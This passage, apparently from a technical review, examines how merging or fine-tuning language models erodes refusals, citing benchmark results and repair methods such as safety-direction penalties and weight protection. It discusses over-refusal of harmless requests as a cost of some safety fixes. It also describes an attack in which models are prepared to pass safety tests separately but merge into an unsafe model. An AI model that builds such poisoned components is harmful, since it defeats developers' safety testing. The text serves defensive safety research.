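A merged model can also look safe because it is too damaged to follow harmful instructions. One Llama-2 merge made with Model Stock could barely follow instructions, so Ma and colleagues did not score its safety.

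### Merging models that are already aligned

The risk is smaller when every delta starts from the same aligned chat model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Mix Data or Merge Models?*, 2025) trained five versions each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on different combinations of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness data. They merged the versions with 12 existing methods and their own, RESM, which extends TSV-Merge by choosing how many directions to keep in each layer. They also trained single models on mixtures of all the data.

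Salad-Bench measures how safely a model answers harmful requests. OR-Bench measures whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | Llama: Salad-Bench | Llama: OR-Bench | Mistral: Salad-Bench | Mistral: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | 92.4 | 27.9 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
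| Average of five versions | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |

Across all the merging methods, Llama's Salad-Bench score stayed between 88 and 92, and every Mistral merge was safer than the original. Averaging weakened only the safety gains from the new training. Harmlessness training alone raised Mistral's Salad-Bench score by 7.4 points, while averaging the five versions raised it by 3.4. That is fairly close to the additive prediction of 2.5 points, the mean of the five separate effects.

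Yang and colleagues report that RESM raised Llama's harmlessness score from 59.1 to 79.6, but that score is the mean of Salad-Bench and OR-Bench. The entire rise came from OR-Bench, while the Salad-Bench score fell by 1.2 points. The model became much more willing to answer harmless requests and slightly less safe on harmful ones. RESM improved both scores for Mistral.

Whether merging is safer than mixing the training data depends on the model. On Salad-Bench, the best data mixture was safer than the merging method RESM for Llama but less safe for Mistral. RESM raised average helpfulness slightly for both models, by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

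### Skill training that shifts refusals

Starting from an aligned chat model avoids dilution, but fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken a specialist's safety, as it did in the models that SafeMERGE repaired. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied this effect during training, without merging any models. They fine-tuned chat versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in maths, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. Scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, changed by less than three points.

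The researchers then looked for activation directions that could explain the change:

1. For the safety direction, they paired 520 harmful requests with both a refusal and a compliant reply, and subtracted the average activations for compliance from those for refusal.
2. For the reasoning direction, they subtracted the average activations for the model's incorrect solutions from those for correct solutions.
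3. They computed the cosine between the two directions in each layer, after adjusting for directions in which the activations always vary strongly.

The cosine was negative throughout the middle and late layers, averaging about −0.13. A shift of length 1 along the reasoning direction therefore moves the adjusted activations about 0.13 away from safety. This coupling is weak, but refusal can depend on a small component of the activations. In a merge, the shifts from several reasoning deltas could also add up.

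Requests whose activations moved further from safety tended to show larger increases in harm, with rank correlations of 0.48 for the 3B model and 0.28 for the 7B model. In the 7B model, the five layers where training most affected safety all moved away from the safety direction. In the 3B model, the shifts in the corresponding layers almost cancelled out, but harmful answers still doubled. A uniform push away from safety therefore can't explain the increase in harm in both models.

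Stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which penalising movement along the safety direction during training reduced harmful answers to 10.0% and 11.3%. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers did not restore safety because the shift persisted in later layers, so the penalty had to cover 14. After the repair, GPQA scores were 3.8 and 2.0 points below those of the original models. In the 7B model, the penalty also made long reasoning less common. Harmful answers had been concentrated in long responses, so the improvement may come partly from a change in response style.

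The effect does not always occur. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues looked for a loss of safety without a loss of reasoning ability in Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Qwen2.5-14B, and did not find it in any of them. Training the 3B Qwen model on a different maths dataset did not produce it either.

In Llama-3 models, Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap between the 20% of weights most important for safety and the 20% most important for maths or code, especially in the attention layers. This is some indirect evidence that safety and these skills share features, but it doesn't show whether maths training changes the shared weights in a way that reduces refusals.

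### Why testing the parts cannot certify the whole

Shifts that add up in a merge can remove refusals, just as they can break a skill. If an aligned model has a refusal logit of 4 and each of three skill deltas lowers it by 1.5, a specialist with one delta still refuses 92% of the time, which might pass a safety test. A merge with all three deltas refuses only 38% of the time. Pass/fail tests on the specialists don't reveal this danger because they don't measure how much of each one's safety margin remains.

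Measuring the margins would solve that problem only if the effects add. If there is a cross-term, a delta that doesn't affect refusals by itself can remove them when combined with another, as in the two-weight model where refusal was w₁(1 − w₂). *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that each test as safe but merge into an unsafe one. A developer who downloads models from strangers therefore can't rely on each model's safety score, even if it is accurate.

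A safety test applies only to the weights that were tested. Twelve adapters can be merged in more than 4,000 ways, even if each is either left out or added in full, and in unlimited ways if the coefficients vary. Testing the individual models still helps reject bad ones, but the developer also has to test the merge that users will receive.

Whether a merged model appears to have lost safety also depends on the test. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models whose answers stay below a toxicity classifier's threshold while their internal measurements drift away from those of a safety specialist. Its method uses such measurements to constrain the merge, so the drift is weaker evidence of danger than harmful answers would be, but it is a reason to look more closely at borderline answers.

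### Choosing coefficients, protecting weights and aligning afterwards

The simplest remedy is to include safety data when choosing the coefficients. Hammoud and colleagues proposed generating synthetic safety examples and optimising the merge on these and examples of each skill. In the four-model example, raising the safety coefficient from ¼ to 1 and keeping the others unchanged would restore the refusal rate to 98% without reducing maths accuracy. If the deltas have equal length and are at right angles, the merged model is only 1.09 times as far from the base as each specialist is.

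Real deltas leave less room for such a choice. A larger coefficient for the safety delta also strengthens its side effects, such as refusing harmless requests. The refusal specialist that Choudhary and colleagues trained answered only 69% of these. In the Mistral experiments, a chat-delta coefficient of at least 0.7 reduced harmful answers but worsened maths performance. The setting that Ma and colleagues highlight as balanced had a harmful-answer rate of 11% and a GSM8K score of 49.7%, slightly below the chat model's GSM8K score before the merge. Anyone choosing coefficients should therefore use data that includes harmless requests that look dangerous, and test the final choice on a separate set of requests.

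Protecting weights gives finer control than one coefficient per delta. LED does this in three steps:

1. For each task, multiply every weight by the gradient of the loss on example answers. Large values mark the weights that matter most.
2. For each delta, keep only the weights that rank highly in both the base model and the specialist.
3. Where more than one delta has kept the same weight, discard those changes, then add what remains.

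The method worked well for Llama-3 and code. The merge answered fewer harmful requests than the chat model and solved more MBPP problems than the code specialist, though it scored slightly lower than the specialist on a second programming test (37.8% versus 42.7%). For Mistral, the third step made the merge safer but removed almost all of its gain on GSM8K. Adding that step reduced the share of HarmBench requests the merge answered from 63.0% to 16.0%, but it also lowered the GSM8K score from 72.9% to 50.3%, about the same as the chat model's 50.2%. Most merges of the Llama-3 chat and maths models, including LED's, also scored at least 20 points lower on GSM8K than both parents. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain only harmful requests, so part of LED's improvement could be over-refusal.

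Protecting the components that a behaviour depends on may not preserve the behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that each model needed for its task. Their merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading specialist needed, but merging had changed those heads' weights, and none of the merged models graded more than 12.9% of requests correctly.

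The remaining option is to align the merged model itself, either with further safety training or with a safety vector. Ma and colleagues object that training needs labelled data and more computation, and leaves the underlying conflict between weights unresolved. But this approach adjusts the exact model that users will receive, so it can correct a loss of safety even if nobody knows whether dilution, a bad specialist or shared features caused it. The training can also weaken the merged skills, so the developer has to retest both safety and skills, and repeat the process after adding another delta.
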